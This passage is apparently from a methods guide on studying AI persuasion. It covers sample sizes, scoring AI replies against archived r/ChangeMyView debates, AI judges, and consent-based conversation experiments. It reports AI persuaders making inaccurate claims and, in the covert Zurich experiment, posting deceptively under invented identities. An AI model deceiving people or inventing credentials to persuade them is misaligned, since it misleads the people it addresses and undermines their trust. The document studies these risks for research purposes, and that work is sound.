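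A delta has no earlier version to adjust for, and it is rare. Suppose a researcher wants to tell a delta rate of 3% from one of 6%, again as an illustration. For two rates p and q, the formula becomes

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p(1 - p) + q(1 - q)] ÷ (p - q)²

which gives 7.84 × 0.0855 ÷ 0.0009, or about 745 posts per group. The researcher would expect only about 22 deltas in one group and 45 in the other.

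Initial samples need to be larger than this to allow for dropouts and deleted posts. In the petition study, 4.0% of the September participants dropped out after the software had assigned them to a group. At that rate, a researcher who needs 1,270 complete responses per group would need to recruit about 1,320. If 55% of posts disappeared, as in the Zurich experiment, it would take about 1,660 posts per group to end up with 745, and the larger sample would not correct the bias from selective deletion.

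The choice of comparison also affects the sample size, because detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many people. With a standard deviation of 27 and no baseline measurement, about 69 people per group are enough to detect a 12.9-point lead over a neutral chat, while detecting a 4.6-point lead over elite debaters takes about 540 per group. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* did not base its sample size on such a calculation. The researchers aimed for about 1,000 conversations with each kind of human persuader, as many as their time and budget allowed.

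Human persuaders complicate the choice of sample size because each one usually holds many conversations. The 19 canvassers in that study's attitude experiment held 975, or about 51 each. If some persuaders are much better than others, 51 conversations held by one persuader provide less information than 51 held by different persuaders, so the researcher should recruit more persuaders as well as more participants. The persuaders within each group in this experiment differed little in skill, so the loss of information was probably small.

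The same arithmetic applies to covert tests. The Zurich team would have needed about 22,600 posts per arm to detect the one-point difference between personalised and generic replies with 80% power. About 160 remained in each arm, so the team had an 80% chance of detecting an improvement only if personalisation raised the rate from 17% to about 30%.

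## Scoring AI replies against archived debates

Archival evaluation avoids deceiving the posters of archived threads because they never read the AI's replies. Someone else has to judge whether a reply would have persuaded the poster, and most of the method's difficulties come from substituting that judgment for the poster's own reaction.

### How threads became labelled data

Tan, Niculae and colleagues (2016), in *Winning Arguments*, turned r/ChangeMyView into a data set that researchers still use. They collected about 20,600 threads from January 2013 to August 2015, with some 1.26 million posts and comments. Each delta goes to a particular comment and a program called DeltaBot confirms the award, so the researchers could label comments with a delta as successful and the rest as unsuccessful. They counted only deltas from the original poster, although other members can award them too.

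Tan and colleagues paired each line of argument that earned a delta with the failed one in the same thread whose opening reply had the most similar vocabulary. Comparing all successful comments with all unsuccessful ones would partly have shown which opinions are easy to change. They measured similarity with the Jaccard index, which is the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words in both combined, leaving out common words such as "the". If one reply has 40 such words, another has 50, and 15 appear in both, the similarity is 15 ÷ 75, or 0.2. Both replies in a pair address the same person and opinion and raise roughly the same objection, so they differ mainly in how the challengers put their case.

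The researchers kept only threads with at least 10 challengers and at least three failed attempts before the poster's last comment, so that the poster had probably seen competing arguments. They also dropped opening replies of fewer than 50 words, many of which were clarifying questions. This left 3,456 pairs for developing their models and 807 pairs from the last four months for a single final test.

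A simple statistical model that compared the wording of each reply with the wording of the post picked the winner in 65.1% of the final pairs, each made up of two similar replies to the same person. A model that used only the words in the replies was right 59.6% of the time, about the same as one that used only their length, and guessing would be right 50% of the time. Successful replies tended to be longer and calmer, to link to sources, and to use words that the poster had not used. Tan and colleagues do not claim that any of these features causes persuasion. The first model was still wrong about a third of the time, which suggests that a delta depends on much besides style.

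### OpenAI's test

OpenAI (2025) describes its own archival evaluation in the system card for o3-mini, the document in which it reported the model's safety tests. The procedure has five steps:

1. Collect existing posts from r/ChangeMyView. OpenAI's example is a poster who thinks that visitors should take their shoes off by default.
2. Collect persuasive human replies to serve as the baseline.
3. Prompt the models to write replies that try to change the poster's view.
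4. Show human raters the post and one reply, from either a person or a model, and ask them to grade its persuasiveness from 1 to 5 using a rubric.
5. Collect 3,000 grades and compare those of the human and AI replies.

Raters grade human and AI replies separately. OpenAI then calculates the probability that a randomly selected AI reply has a higher grade than a randomly selected human one. It calls this probability the model's percentile relative to humans, and a score of 50 means that AI and human replies do equally well.

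OpenAI reported that GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini all scored between the 80th and 90th percentiles, and said that clearly superhuman performance would be far above the 95th. Its text gives only that range, but people usually quote exact scores of 38 for GPT-3.5, 77 for o1-mini and 82 for o3-mini. OpenAI has long since replaced all these models, but designers still need to know how to interpret such scores.

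### What a score of 82 means

Suppose that the grades of human and AI replies both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with the same standard deviation, and that the average AI grade is d standard deviations higher. If someone draws one AI reply and one human reply at random, the difference between their grades has an average of d and a standard deviation of √2, because the two variances add up. The probability that the AI reply has the higher grade is then

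P = Φ(d ÷ √2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. For P = 0.82, d ÷ √2 is 0.915, so d is about 1.3. The same calculation gives the other rows of this table.

| Score | Gap between AI and human averages, in standard deviations | Share of human replies that the average AI reply beats |
|---|---|---|
| 38 | -0.43 | 33% |
| 77 | 1.04 | 85% |
| 82 | 1.29 | 90% |
| 95 | 2.33 | 99% |

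The last column shows why "percentile" is misleading here. If a model scores 82, its average reply beats 90% of human replies. The score is lower because it averages the percentiles of the model's individual replies, and the worst replies pull that average down.

Real grades from 1 to 5 are not normally distributed, and many will be equal. OpenAI does not explain how it counts ties. Suppose the AI reply has the higher grade in 70% of random pairings, the same grade in 24% and a lower one in 6%. The score is 70 if ties count as losses and 82 if each counts as half a win. Careless grading also affects the score, because random error widens the spread of grades without changing the gap between the averages. If random error doubled the variance, a score of 82 would fall to 74.

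The score measures how AI replies rate against human ones. A score of 82 does not mean that 82% of readers changed their minds, and it is possible that none did. If raters gave every human reply a 1 and every AI reply a 2, the model would score 100 even though the raters thought its replies were weak.

A typical human comment is also easy to beat, since only about one in 100 earns a delta. Tan and colleagues found that about 70% of posters gave no deltas even in threads with at least 10 replies from challengers and at least one from the poster. AI replies could earn deltas three times as often as typical comments and still fail about 97% of the time.

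OpenAI's description leaves it unclear which human replies it used. OpenAI calls them "persuasive" when describing its procedure, which suggests replies that had earned deltas, but it defines the score using "a randomly selected human response". The choice could change the score substantially. If raters grade delta-winning replies one standard deviation above ordinary ones, a model that scores 82 against ordinary replies would score only 58 against the winners, while one that scores 82 against the winners would score about 95 against ordinary replies. Anyone who reports such a test should publish the rule for choosing the human replies.

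Researchers can avoid this uncertainty by commissioning the human arguments, so that readers of the study know who wrote them and under what conditions. Anthropic, another AI developer, commissioned arguments this way in an older study with 3,832 participants. It randomly assigned three people to each claim, asked each for a persuasive message of about 250 words, and promised a bonus to the most persuasive author. Its models wrote messages of about the same length on the same claims. The drawback is that the commissioned writers addressed readers in general, whereas a forum member answers one person's stated reasons.

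### How OpenAI dropped the test

The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's policy for deciding which dangerous capabilities to test before it releases a model. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework on 15 April 2025, but it had already stopped reporting the ChangeMyView test. The *GPT-4.5 System Card*, dated 27 February 2025, rates that model a medium persuasion risk and lists only two persuasion tests, both of which used another AI model as the target. In it, OpenAI wrote that it was reconsidering its approach because real-world persuasion depends on more than persuasive writing. Personalisation, distribution at scale and repeated exposure also matter, and grading a single reply to a single post measures none of them.

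OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only risks of "severe harm", defined as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. OpenAI concluded that persuasion did not fit this definition and said it would deal with the risk through its rules for model behaviour, its ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and its investigations of influence operations.

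Critics objected to the change. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the new version, says persuasion should at least have become a Research Category, the label for capabilities that OpenAI studies but does not yet track formally. It accepts that society has to respond to many aspects of persuasion, but argues that this does not excuse OpenAI. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as an issue for society and regulators, no longer as a core risk.

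Academic researchers still use the forum's archive, and some of their recent work examines how far to trust its deltas.

### The delta as a standard of truth

An AI reply in an archival test cannot earn a delta, because the poster never sees it, but deltas can still be used to check the judges. If raters tend to grade comments that earned deltas higher than similar comments that did not, there is some reason to trust their grades for AI replies. To run this check, a researcher mixes pairs of archived comments, one with a delta and one without, into the rating task and does not tell the raters which is which. With a 5% significance level and 80% power, about 200 pairs are enough to distinguish a judge who picks the delta-winning comment 60% of the time from one who is guessing. OpenAI's account of its test includes no such check, although it would have taken little work.

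The check depends on the quality of the labels, and a missing delta is weak evidence that an argument was bad, partly because timing affects which replies succeed. In threads that attracted at least 10 challengers, Tan and colleagues found that the first two were three times as likely to succeed as the tenth. The advantage remained when they looked only at people commenting for the first time, so experienced members' habit of replying quickly does not explain it. Timing mattered less within their matched pairs, where a model that used only the order of entry picked the winner 54.3% of the time. In an archival test, the AI reply has no position in the order of entry, which removes both the head start that the Zurich accounts had and the competition that a real reply would face.

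The archive also doesn't show whether a comment would have succeeded or failed if the poster had read it at a different point in the discussion. A good argument may fail because an earlier one has already changed the poster's mind. Chen, Chen and Li (2026) point out in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* that some replies persuade the poster only after more discussion. A data set that counts only deltas given directly to the first reply, as theirs does, records those replies as failures.

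Only the poster's delta counts, and r/ChangeMyView's posters are an unusual group. They choose to take part and write in English, and *Change My View?* notes that their posts under-represent polarising political topics and non-Western issues. A check that works on this archive may therefore not work on election messages.

### Raters who never held the view

Rating a reply to someone else's opinion is different from being persuaded to change one's own. A rater who already thinks shoes should stay on may admire any argument for keeping them on, and a rater who has never thought about the matter has little opinion to change. According to research that Chen and colleagues cite, people tend to think persuasive messages influence others more than themselves. If raters overestimate the effect of human and AI replies equally, the ranking stays the same, but not if AI writing has qualities, such as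 fluency, that impress onlookers more than they persuade people who hold the view.

A researcher can improve on this by first asking potential raters for their opinions and then giving them only posts they agree with. If 40% of people agree with a typical post and the study needs 1,000 raters, the researcher has to screen about 2,500 people when each is offered one post. Offering each person five posts on unrelated subjects reduces that to about 1,090, because 92% will agree with at least one (1 - 0.6⁵). Asking the raters for their opinions again after they read the reply turns the rating task into a small persuasion experiment with informed participants, in which the archive supplies only the topics and the human arguments.

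### Threads that the models may have read

The archive is public and more than ten years old, so its threads may be in a model's training data. The model could then reproduce the winning argument when writing a reply, or the recorded outcome when judging one.

*Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) tests the second possibility. The researchers removed identifying details from exchanges in Tan and colleagues' archive and asked a model whether the reply had changed the poster's view. One version of the question did not mention the forum, and another named it and explained the delta. In the first version, the model was right 53.6% of the time (95% interval 51.2% to 56.1%). It was right about 69.4% of the exchanges without a delta but only 37.9% of those with one. A model that remembered the threads should have done well on both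 kinds, but this one mostly predicted that the poster's view had not changed.

That is reassuring about judging, but it does not show whether a model borrows from arguments in its training data when it writes replies. Researchers can guard against this by using only threads newer than that data, but AI wrote some of the comments in newer threads. The Zurich team's accounts alone posted 1,783 comments, and a researcher who collected a "human" baseline from Reddit in early 2025 could have included some of them. Threads that are both too recent for the model to have trained on and free of AI comments will get harder to find every year.

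### AI models as judges

Human raters cost money, so many researchers use models as judges. Dönmez and Falenska (2025), in *I understand your perspective*, had seven models each answer 50 sociopolitical posts from r/ChangeMyView. They scored the answers for effectiveness and impact with automatic classifiers of argument quality, and used the scores to choose three models for the main analysis. The Zurich team also used a model to choose the best of 16 drafts for each post.

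Chen and colleagues tested how well such judgements match what posters did. From Tan and colleagues' archive they took 2,262 posts with at least one delta given directly to a first reply. They paired each successful reply with a randomly chosen unsuccessful one from the same thread, giving 3,016 pairs. Eight models, in the role of the original poster, then judged each reply separately on whether it had changed "their" view.

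The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. The models' scores ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5. Because exactly half of the replies had earned a delta, kappa here is 1 less than twice the share of correct answers. The best model was therefore right 59% of the time and the worst 54%.

The 59% for judging single replies isn't directly comparable with the 65.1% that a much simpler model achieved in 2016 at choosing the better of two replies, which is an easier task. Under the same assumption of normal scores with equal spread, a judge who is right 59% of the time about single replies would pick the winner of a pair about 62% of the time. That is close to the accuracy Tan and colleagues got from the length of the replies. The conversion is rough because the two studies also chose their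 unsuccessful replies differently, and because a model that leans towards "yes" or "no" does worse on single replies than it could.

That lean can be extreme, and it depends on how the researcher asks the question. When Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite played the poster, it wrongly accepted 37.6% of all the replies and wrongly rejected 8.0%, so it accepted about 80% overall. Asked to predict as an observer whether the poster had changed their mind, it accepted only about 20%. All eight models were harder to persuade as observers. An absolute figure, such as a prediction that 30% of posters will change their minds, therefore reflects the prompt more than the posters.

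Models also respond to different features of an argument than people do. Replies that used words absent from the post did better with the human posters and worse with the models. Replies that relied on emotion alone persuaded the posters 41.7% of the time and the models 24.3%, though such replies made up only 1% of the sample. When a reply combined an appeal to credibility, such as professional expertise or personal experience, with another kind of appeal, it persuaded the models more often than the posters.

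This last bias matters for tests of AI persuaders because a judge that gives too much credit to claims of expertise will favour drafts that invent a profession or a past. The tournament in the Zurich experiment may have had this effect, which could help explain why so many of the experiment's comments claimed an identity, though nobody has tested that explanation.

Adding more AI judges is unlikely to solve the problem, because the eight models agreed with each other much more than with the posters, and averaging does not remove errors that judges share. AI judges can still be useful for discarding obviously poor drafts before people read the rest. A team that uses them for more than that should first measure how often they pick the delta-winning reply in the team's own sample, and publish that figure next to the score of the AI being tested. Newer models may do better than the ones Chen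 and colleagues tested, so each judge needs its own check.

### What researchers owe the authors of archived posts

The people who wrote the posts did not agree to their use in this research. Chen and colleagues say in their ethics statement that they did not need approval from a review board because they used public data, left out usernames and recruited no participants. That settles the procedural question but not what researchers owe the people whose posts they use.

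There is a reasonable case that researchers owe little to the people who wrote the archived posts. Members of r/ChangeMyView publish their opinions for anyone to read and ask strangers to criticise them. An archival test doesn't contact these members, so it cannot conceal anything from them in a conversation or change what they believe. The forum's moderators cited OpenAI's test as an alternative to the Zurich design.

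On the other hand, members wrote their posts for a forum, where they expected replies and could delete what they had written. Some posts reveal a person's politics, religion or health. A member who is happy to argue with strangers may not want to help a company measure how well its product changes minds.

Researchers' obligations to posters depend largely on how they use the posts. Scoring replies privately exposes nobody, but quoting a post word for word in a publication can identify its author even without the username, because anyone can search for the sentence. Paraphrasing prevents this and takes little effort. Inferring a poster's age, ethnicity or politics to personalise the AI's reply would repeat the most intrusive part of the Zurich design on people who are equally unaware of it. Training a model on members' successful arguments also goes further than testing one, since it uses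 their work to build a persuasive model that someone might later use on them. A team that plans to do either should ask the community first.

Tan and colleagues excluded threads whose posters had already deleted their accounts when the researchers collected the data, but downloaded copies still contain posts deleted later. Researchers can compare their copy with the live forum before each new study and remove anything that has been deleted. Removing these posts distorts the comparison much less than it would in a covert test, because the AI's reply cannot have caused the deletion. Some bias is still possible, because a poster may have deleted a thread in response to the human replies in it.

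Unlike the people who wrote the archived debates, the raters are participants in the ordinary sense, but researchers sometimes overlook them when describing archival tests as research on existing data. Raters read arguments that a model wrote to be as persuasive as possible, on subjects they may care about, and some of those arguments may contain false claims. Researchers should tell them this before they agree to take part, and tell them at the end which claims were false.

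## Running a conversation experiment with informed participants

In a conversation experiment, people who have agreed to take part discuss one of their own opinions with a persuader, and the researchers measure that opinion before and after. Participants can answer the persuader, whereas a rater in an archival test only reads a single reply. The University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, used this design to compare AI with several kinds of human persuader. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* describes their four experiments, which ran from October 2025 to May 2026 and included 6,923 persuadees and 18,978 conversations.

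### The seven steps

Researchers usually work in this order:

1. They recruit participants, set the conditions for taking part and state the pay. The Institute and Oxford team used Prolific, accepted adults fluent in English and paid persuadees about £12 an hour.
2. They obtain informed consent. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, an earlier series of experiments with 76,977 UK adults, the consent form explained that the study might involve a conversation with an AI model.
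3. They measure the attitude. Participants say how far they agree with a statement, such as a proposed policy. The Institute and Oxford team averaged three questions, each answered from 0 to 100.
4. They randomise. Software assigns each participant to a persuader or to an active control.
5. They hold the conversation, with a minimum and a maximum length.
6. They ask the same questions again straight away.
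7. They debrief the participants.

Participants answer the attitude question before randomisation so that their assigned group cannot influence their first answer. Any check that people are willing to write proper replies also belongs before randomisation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, people who failed a short writing test never entered the experiment, so their absence could not make one group differ from another.

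The effect is the change among persuadees minus the change in the control group. The Institute and Oxford team estimated it with a statistical model that adjusts for each person's starting attitude, the issue, and the number of conversations the person had already held, since persuadees could return to discuss another issue. The model also accounts for similarities between conversations that share a persuader or a persuadee, which would otherwise make the results look more certain than they are.

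Asking for the opinion first shows participants what the study is about, and someone who has just given a number may want to stay consistent with it. A researcher who worries about this can skip step 3 for a random part of the sample and see whether the effect changes.

The debriefing has to deal with false claims, because participants do not reliably notice them. In the Institute and Oxford experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with how strongly persuadees felt that their partner had lied or made things up. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, the most persuasive versions of the AI made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and about 30% of those, or six or seven, were inaccurate. A general warning at the end does not correct them. Both teams already had software that picked out each claim and checked it against the web. A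 designer could run such software before the debriefing, show each participant the claims that failed, and say that the software makes mistakes too.

### Putting people and AI in the same queue

Because human persuaders, unlike an AI system, aren't available at all times, the Institute and Oxford team collected data in four-hour windows each day while they were logged in. A web application assigned each persuadee on arrival. The two parties took strict turns. The persuadee could leave after two turns, and the conversation ended after ten turns or when either party had been inactive for four minutes. The typical conversation on a policy issue lasted six turns and 14 minutes.

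Live matching can bias a randomised comparison. Persuadees assigned to a human waited longer and were less likely to get a partner, because a human persuader had to be available. If impatient people gave up, and they are also harder to persuade, the human persuaders would face an easier audience than the AI. The researchers checked and found that neither the missed matches nor the longer wait changed the AI's lead.

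Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, avoided most of the problem by assigning participants at fixed intervals. Every five minutes, their software assigned everyone who had finished the opening survey to conditions and paired them off. People due to debate GPT-4 therefore waited as long as those due to debate a person, and anyone who lost patience left before being assigned to a group. This method is simple to build and suits a study in which any participant can serve as a persuader. A researcher paying 19 canvassers at an hourly rate of £140 has more reason to keep each of them busy.

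Human persuaders may also use AI themselves. Salvi and colleagues banned it and excluded 20 debates in which a participant had clearly broken the rule. The Institute and Oxford team disabled copying and pasting, and human persuaders could not type while they waited for a reply. These rules keep the comparison clean but may slow people down. A campaign worker can normally paste in an answer prepared earlier, so the experiments may slightly understate how persuasive people are.

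### From lay people to champion debaters

The Institute and Oxford team tested five groups of human persuaders, with growing amounts of skill, money and preparation.

The lay persuaders were 132 Prolific workers, representative of the UK population. They had no preparation, and the best tenth received a £10 bonus. To find talented amateurs, the researchers held a three-week tournament in which 1,154 workers tried to persuade a separate pool of 2,634 people. They invited roughly the top tenth to the main experiment, and 87 took part. The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They voted on which policies to argue about, and each was paid for about eight hours of research and held about five practice conversations. Forty-three later returned for coaching. The 19 professional canvassers came from a UK fundraising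 firm and had typically held around 10,000 conversations in their careers.

All these groups except the lay persuaders competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The tournament winners and debaters also earned a bonus for every conversation, equal to £15 multiplied by the ratio of their effect to the AI's. A debater who matched the AI would have earned £15, and the average bonus was about £8.50.

The AI's average effect of 12.9 points exceeded that of every human group. The human averages could hide a few highly persuasive individuals, so the researchers also estimated each persuader's effect in the first two experiments. None of the 318 estimates exceeded the AI's. Among persuadees who initially opposed the policy, 48% of those who talked with the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% across the human groups.

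The lead was 8.7 points for persuadees a quarter of the way up the scale of initial agreement and 3.7 points for those three quarters of the way up, perhaps partly because people who already agree have less room to move. A study that recruits mainly sympathetic people will therefore report a smaller lead than one that recruits opponents.

### Slowing the AI down

The debaters had two four-hour coaching sessions in which they could talk with the AI, read its instructions, see how far each of their own conversations had moved the persuadee, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable claims per conversation. Their persuasive effect rose by 1.0 point, with a 95% interval from -0.5 to 2.5, so the coaching may not have made them more persuasive.

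The researchers suspected that the AI won through volume. Debaters had written about 54 words per reply and taken about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. So they added a version of the AI limited to about 51 words and 92 seconds. Models follow length instructions only loosely, and the researchers corrected the target every day with the formula

next target = (E - p × M) ÷ (1 - p)

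where E is the length they wanted on average, M is the model's average so far and p is the share of the planned sample already collected. If a model has averaged 61 words over the first 40% of its conversations and the goal is 51, its next target is (51 - 0.4 × 61) ÷ 0.6, or about 44 words. The early excess and the later shortfall then cancel out.

The estimated difference in persuasive effect between the limited AI and the coached debaters was 0.0 points, with an interval from -1.7 to 1.6. The AI's checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Persuadees rated it much lower for strong arguments and for teaching them something, while its ratings for enjoyment and for understanding them fell about half as much. Across all the human and AI conditions in the first two experiments, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, and the number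 of accurate claims explained 75%.

These comparisons help with the Zurich question because forum discussions are slow. The Zurich accounts waited at least ten minutes before posting, and a human member can spend an evening on a reply. Speed therefore gives an AI system little advantage over a motivated person on a forum, although it still lets the system write to many more posters. An AI system's lead in live chat probably doesn't predict its lead in a forum thread well, so researchers studying forums should give human writers as much time as they would have on a forum.

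### A donation instead of an opinion

The fourth experiment measured donations to the charity Save the Children. Persuadees talked with an AI model (Claude Opus 4.6), one of 18 canvassers, or a neutral AI, and could then donate any part of a £1 study bonus. The researchers chose the charity to suit the canvassers, whose firm had raised £824,297 for it between 2016 and 2023. They told the AI to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves, a strategy that had prompted action in the petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues.

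Compared with the neutral chat, the AI raised donations by 21.3 percentage points of the bonus, or about 21 pence per person. The canvassers raised them by 6.6 points. More people donated after talking with the AI, and those who donated gave more.

The study's summary describes the AI as "more than 3x" as effective as the canvassers, while a June 2026 version with a slightly different title gives the ratio as nearly three. The ratio is very uncertain because the canvassers' effect is small and has a wide interval, from 1.5 to 11.6 points. Even if the AI's figure were exact, it could be anything from about twice to 14 times theirs. The difference of 14.7 points is the better figure to quote because its estimate is much more precise, with an interval from 11.3 to 18.1. The canvassers also had to type, and the researchers accept that people may be more persuasive in speech or face to face, which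 they did not test.

### Three other ways to set it up

*The Levers of Political Persuasion* used only AI persuaders. Because they did not have to match people with each other, the researchers could use 707 political issues and 19 models, and randomise several features of the AI at once, including its size, training, instructions and information about the participant. Prompting the AI to provide facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for telling it to be as persuasive as possible. An estimated tenfold increase in training computation added about 1.6 points. The most persuasive combinations of features moved opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points among people who had disagreed at the start.

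The large sample also let the researchers measure small effects. Giving the AI participants' personal information, such as their initial opinion, age and party, added 0.43 points, with an interval from 0.22 to 0.64. This estimate is far more precise than the Zurich sample allowed, and here the participants supplied the information themselves.

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues used the procedure in three election campaigns and published the results in *Nature* in December 2025. Waldron (2026) writes in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* that more than 2,300 Americans, 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles each talked with a chatbot that argued for one of two leading candidates, chosen at random. Participants knew that they were talking with an AI and, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), that it would try to persuade them, two facts that the Zurich team had said people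 must not know.

The chatbots still persuaded informed participants. Two months before the 2024 US election, the chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. Waldron reports that the chatbot arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards him, while Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads*, which quotes Czarnek, gives 2.3. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points. David Rand, a senior member of the team, told AFP that about one in 10 respondents in those two countries changed their stated vote, compared with about one in 25 in the United States, according to a report carried by the Nigerian newspaper Vanguard. A stated vote is an intention, as Rand pointed out, and nobody checked how respondents actually voted.

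Those figures cover only people who opposed the candidate, so they are not directly comparable with the 12.9 points in the Institute and Oxford experiments, which is an average over everyone. Opponents move further, so the gap between changing someone's mind on a policy and changing it on a presidential candidate is probably wider than the difference between the figures.

Lin and colleagues chose the direction of persuasion at random so that the experiments would not shift opinion overall. This is a sensible precaution in an election, but the effects cancel out only if both chatbots are equally persuasive. Suppose a quarter of the US sample moved 3.9 points towards Harris, a quarter moved 1.51 points towards Trump, and the rest, who talked with a chatbot on their own side, did not change. The whole sample would shift by about 0.6 points towards Harris. With a few thousand participants that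 is negligible, but a designer can reduce it further by running a pilot and then assigning fewer conversations to the more persuasive side.

Salvi and colleagues recruited 900 people in the United States for formal debates between December 2023 and April 2024. They gave each person a question, such as whether students should wear school uniforms, and a side to defend. The opponent was either another participant or GPT-4, and in half of the conditions the opponent received the person's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and politics. Each side had four minutes to open, three to rebut and three to conclude.

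Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the conversation. The researchers reversed the scale for those defending the proposition, so that a rise always meant a move towards the opponent's view. For example, someone who defended uniforms and went from 4 to 3 would count as going from 2 to 3.

GPT-4 with access to participants' personal information raised their odds of greater agreement with their opponent by 81.2%, compared with a human opponent who had none. Salvi and colleagues also express this as GPT-4 being more persuasive 64.4% of the time (1.812 ÷ 2.812), but that percentage leaves out ties. If 40% of comparisons were ties, GPT-4 would be more persuasive in about 39% of all comparisons and the human in about 21%.

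The article originally reported that GPT-4 with personal information also beat GPT-4 without it. In September 2026, *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) withdrew that claim because of a calculation error. The difference in odds is 48.7%, but its interval runs from -2.9% to 127.6%. Each combination of opponent and information had only 150 debates, which was enough to show a large advantage over people but not whether personalisation caused it.

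The format also affects opinions. In every condition except GPT-4 with personal information, people tended to end up more attached to the side they had defended. Arguing for a position can strengthen belief in it, so an AI opponent may be more persuasive than a human one merely because it leaves people less entrenched. Salvi and colleagues call their work a proof of concept and say its ecological validity is limited. Assigning sides makes matching easy, but it suits a study of debating better than one of persuasion.

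### When participants leave unevenly

In the Institute and Oxford experiments, between 3.5% and 5.0% of persuadees with a partner left before giving a final answer. That loss is much smaller than the 55% of posts that disappeared from the Zurich analysis, but it was uneven in the first two experiments, where fewer people left the AI and control groups than the human groups.

The researchers used Lee bounds, which economists use to find the best and worst cases, to test how much unequal dropout could matter. Suppose 1,000 people join each group, and 970 finish with the AI but only 940 with a human. The researchers would remove 30 people from the AI group to match the human group. They would calculate the result twice, once without the 30 who moved most towards the AI's position and once without the 30 who moved least.

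Suppose the AI group moved 14 points on average and the human group 8, a lead of 6. If the 30 most persuaded people in the AI group moved 60 points each, removing them lowers the AI's average to 12.5 and its lead to 4.5. If the 30 least persuaded moved 25 points in the opposite direction, removing them instead raises the average to 15.2 and the lead to 7.2. The true lead among people who would have stayed in either group is then between 4.5 and 7.2. In the real data, the lower bound stayed above zero.

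*The Levers of Political Persuasion* used a simpler method for its dropout rates of 1.7% to 3.5%. The researchers assumed that anyone who left had not changed their mind, used their earlier answer as the final one, and found that the main results held. This is easier to explain than Lee bounds but less cautious, since some people may leave because the AI annoyed them and pushed them the other way. With dropout this low, the two methods rarely give different results. When a tenth of a group is missing, researchers should report the bounds.

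### The gaps that remain

Of the six differences between a study with consent and covert influence on a forum, this design most reduces the difference in outcome. Researchers can measure a change in opinion on a scale, or a gift of real money, although giving away a £1 bonus is very different from voting. They can also choose not to tell participants whether their partner is AI, as the Institute and Oxford team did with persuadees. The design reproduces a private exchange with a chatbot or a campaign worker, but not a public thread with fifty competing replies.

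Paying participants remains a problem. Participants in *The Levers of Political Persuasion* could collect their fixed fee after two turns, yet they stayed for an average of seven turns and nine minutes. This suggests that many found the conversation interesting, but they had already set aside time for the study.

Letting participants refuse the conversation without losing pay makes their attention more like it is in ordinary life, but it requires a much larger sample, because the analysis has to include everyone who received the offer. If one in five accepts, an effect of 12.9 points shrinks to about 2.6. Detecting that takes about 1,720 people per group, 25 times the 69 calculated earlier for a study where everyone takes part. Most studies don't offer this choice, which is one reason their effects look large.

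People who volunteer for studies may also differ from those who never would. In the Institute and Oxford experiments, the AI's lead over people held in each persuadee's first session and was statistically significant in 45 of the 49 subgroups examined. These subgroups contain only volunteers, so they can't show how refusers would respond, but we can calculate how different refusers would have to be to erase the AI's lead. If 30% of the population would never take part and the AI leads canvassers by 5.9 points among everyone else, canvassers would have to beat the AI by almost 14 points among the refusers, which is twice their whole effect on volunteers. If 70% would never take part, canvassers would need to beat it by only 2.5 points among them. The second case may be closer to the truth, since most people have never joined a research panel.

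### Do participants say what the researcher wants to hear?

Demand effects are a particular worry in a persuasion study because participants can easily guess its purpose when the researcher asks for their opinion, arranges an argument against it and then asks for their opinion again.

Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2026), in *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*, tested whether 2,252 people on Prolific would change their responses to match what they thought the researchers expected. They told some participants that the researchers expected an increase, told others to expect a decrease, and gave the rest no hint. The tasks were dividing $1 with a stranger, deciding whether to quit a job that involves infecting animals with diseases for research, and rating how warmly they felt towards people who shared their politics. In the last task, participants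 saw images flashed too briefly to have any real effect, so any change would have come from the hint.

| Response | Hint of an increase | No hint | Hint of a decrease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cents given away, out of 100 | 35 | 32 | 31 |
| Share who would quit the job | 58% | 55% | 53% |
| Change in warmth, on a 100-point scale | 0.04 | 0.14 | -0.19 |

Participants picked up on the hints. In the money task, 57% of those who received the hint of an increase thought the researchers expected large gifts, compared with 14% of those who received no hint. But their behavior barely changed, and none of the differences in the table is statistically significant. Pooled across the three tasks, the hint of an increase raised responses by 0.04 standard deviations, with an interval from -0.05 to 0.13.

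If the same figures applied to attitudes with a standard deviation of 27 points, demand effects would add about one point to a persuasion effect and at most about 3.5, roughly a quarter of the AI's 12.9 points. The warmth task is the closest of the three to a persuasion study because it compares ratings before and after, and its results rule out an increase of more than 0.8 points. But it is also the least likely to show an increase, since few people are unsure how they feel about their own political side.

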